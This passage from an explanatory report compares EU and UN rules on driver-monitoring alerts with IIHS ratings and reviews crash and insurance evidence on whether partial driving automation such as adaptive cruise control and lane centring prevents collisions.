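None of these road studies or surveys assigned drivers to continuous feedback or to warnings, so they don't show which is better. The Tesla drivers, for example, had both. Their touchscreen always showed whether ACC and automated steering were active, and the reminders appeared on the same screen. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent looking at that screen was 8 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 1. This drop may not mean that people stop checking a constant display, as supporters of display-by-exception might argue, because the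 screen also held maps and entertainment, and it showed Autopilot's status, not how close the system was to a limit. Nobody has yet followed owners for a month with a display like Seppelt and Lee's.

### What the rules require

The European Union has required new vehicle types since July 2024, and all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, to have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a warning at 50 km/h or more when the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The driver can turn it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

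This is an attention reminder that does not address the automation's limits. A carmaker may have it switch off automatically while a Level 2 (partial automation) system is active, if that system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted an international regulation based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

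UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and sets the latest time for each alert. The table shows the longest permitted delays, added up from the moment the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away from the road.

| Rule or recommendation | First alert | Sound or vibration | Car starts its emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
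| EU distraction warning, 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | Not required |
| UN Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 s | Usually 5 s, always by 8 s | 18 s |
| UN Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 15 s, or 20 s | 25 s, or 30 s |
| IIHS ratings | 10 s | 10 s, if sound or vibration is the second form | 20 s, unless the car adds a third form of alert |

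The UN limits on hands-off driving are looser than the IIHS recommendation, so a car could comply with the regulation and still lose marks in the ratings. But the regulation defines disengagement as taking the hands off the wheel, and treats a request as met once they return. A car that kept asking a driver already holding the wheel to apply turning force would fit that definition poorly.

Regulation 171 also covers the automation's limits, which it calls system boundaries. When the car detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", and it must do so again when it has reached one. It must also detect failures such as a blocked sensor. Its messages must encourage drivers to understand what the system can do and what they must do themselves.

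But the regulation does not require continuous feedback about how close the automation is to its limits. A single message shortly before a sharp bend could be enough. The car must continuously show the speed limit it has identified, and carmakers may meet the rule on following distance by showing the chosen headway setting all the time, so the omission doesn't reflect a general objection to permanent displays. A display of remaining braking capacity would be allowed, but carmakers have no legal reason to build one.

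Regulation 171 would also limit how such a display could work, because it does not count the instrument panel as a place to look that is relevant to driving. If a driver studied the panel for five seconds, the car would have to issue a request to look at the road. That seems right, and it means a continuous display has to be readable in a glance or use sound or touch.

When the car cannot detect its own limit, the driver may get no message. The regulation requires the manufacturer to document such limits, convince the approval authority that they do not make the system unsafe, and describe the system's limitations in material for owners. For an object like the test-track garbage bag, drivers therefore have to remember what they have read.

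A March 2026 draft would change UN R171's requirements on system boundaries and on detecting disengaged drivers, and set conditions for withholding hands-on requests on motorway-like roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). A separate April proposal would amend the paragraphs on system boundaries and detecting disengaged drivers in the regulation's original version.

In the United States, by contrast, regulators have not vetted the partial automation on sale, although many people assume they have, as Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli point out. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues described NHTSA's guidance on interfaces for driver assistance as almost a decade out of date. IIHS designed its ratings partly to push carmakers towards better safeguards.

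### Crash and insurance records

IIHS and its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence in crash records and insurance claims that partial automation prevents collisions. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes* (2024) notes that the researchers described such features as conveniences, like power windows and heated seats. The research covered older cars, namely Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

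The institute still held this view in 2026. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quotes Jessica Jermakian, the institute's senior vice president of vehicle research, on ACC and lane centring: "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." She added that people are more likely to be distracted when they use it.

Finding no benefit from partial automation doesn't rule one out. IIHS explains that crash-avoidance features stay on all the time, whereas most drivers switch on partial automation only occasionally, and mainly on motorways. Suppose a tenth of crashes would otherwise happen while the system is on, and it prevents a fifth of those. The car's total crash rate would fall by only 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, researchers would need nearly 40,000 crashes among cars with the system and as many among similar cars without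 it. A small harm could go undetected for the same reason.

Emergency features have a much clearer record. Motor1 reports that front crash prevention, which warns of an imminent collision and can brake, has cut front-to-rear collisions by half. This strongly supports discrete warnings backed by automatic braking, at least when a crash is seconds away. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the warning, since the car may brake whether or not the driver responds. It also doesn't show that a warning helps drivers understand their automation. Drivers may learn to rely on last-moment braking too. One of the Australian interviewees described a husband who drove at 120 km/h on rural roads because he expected the car to sound an alarm and brake.
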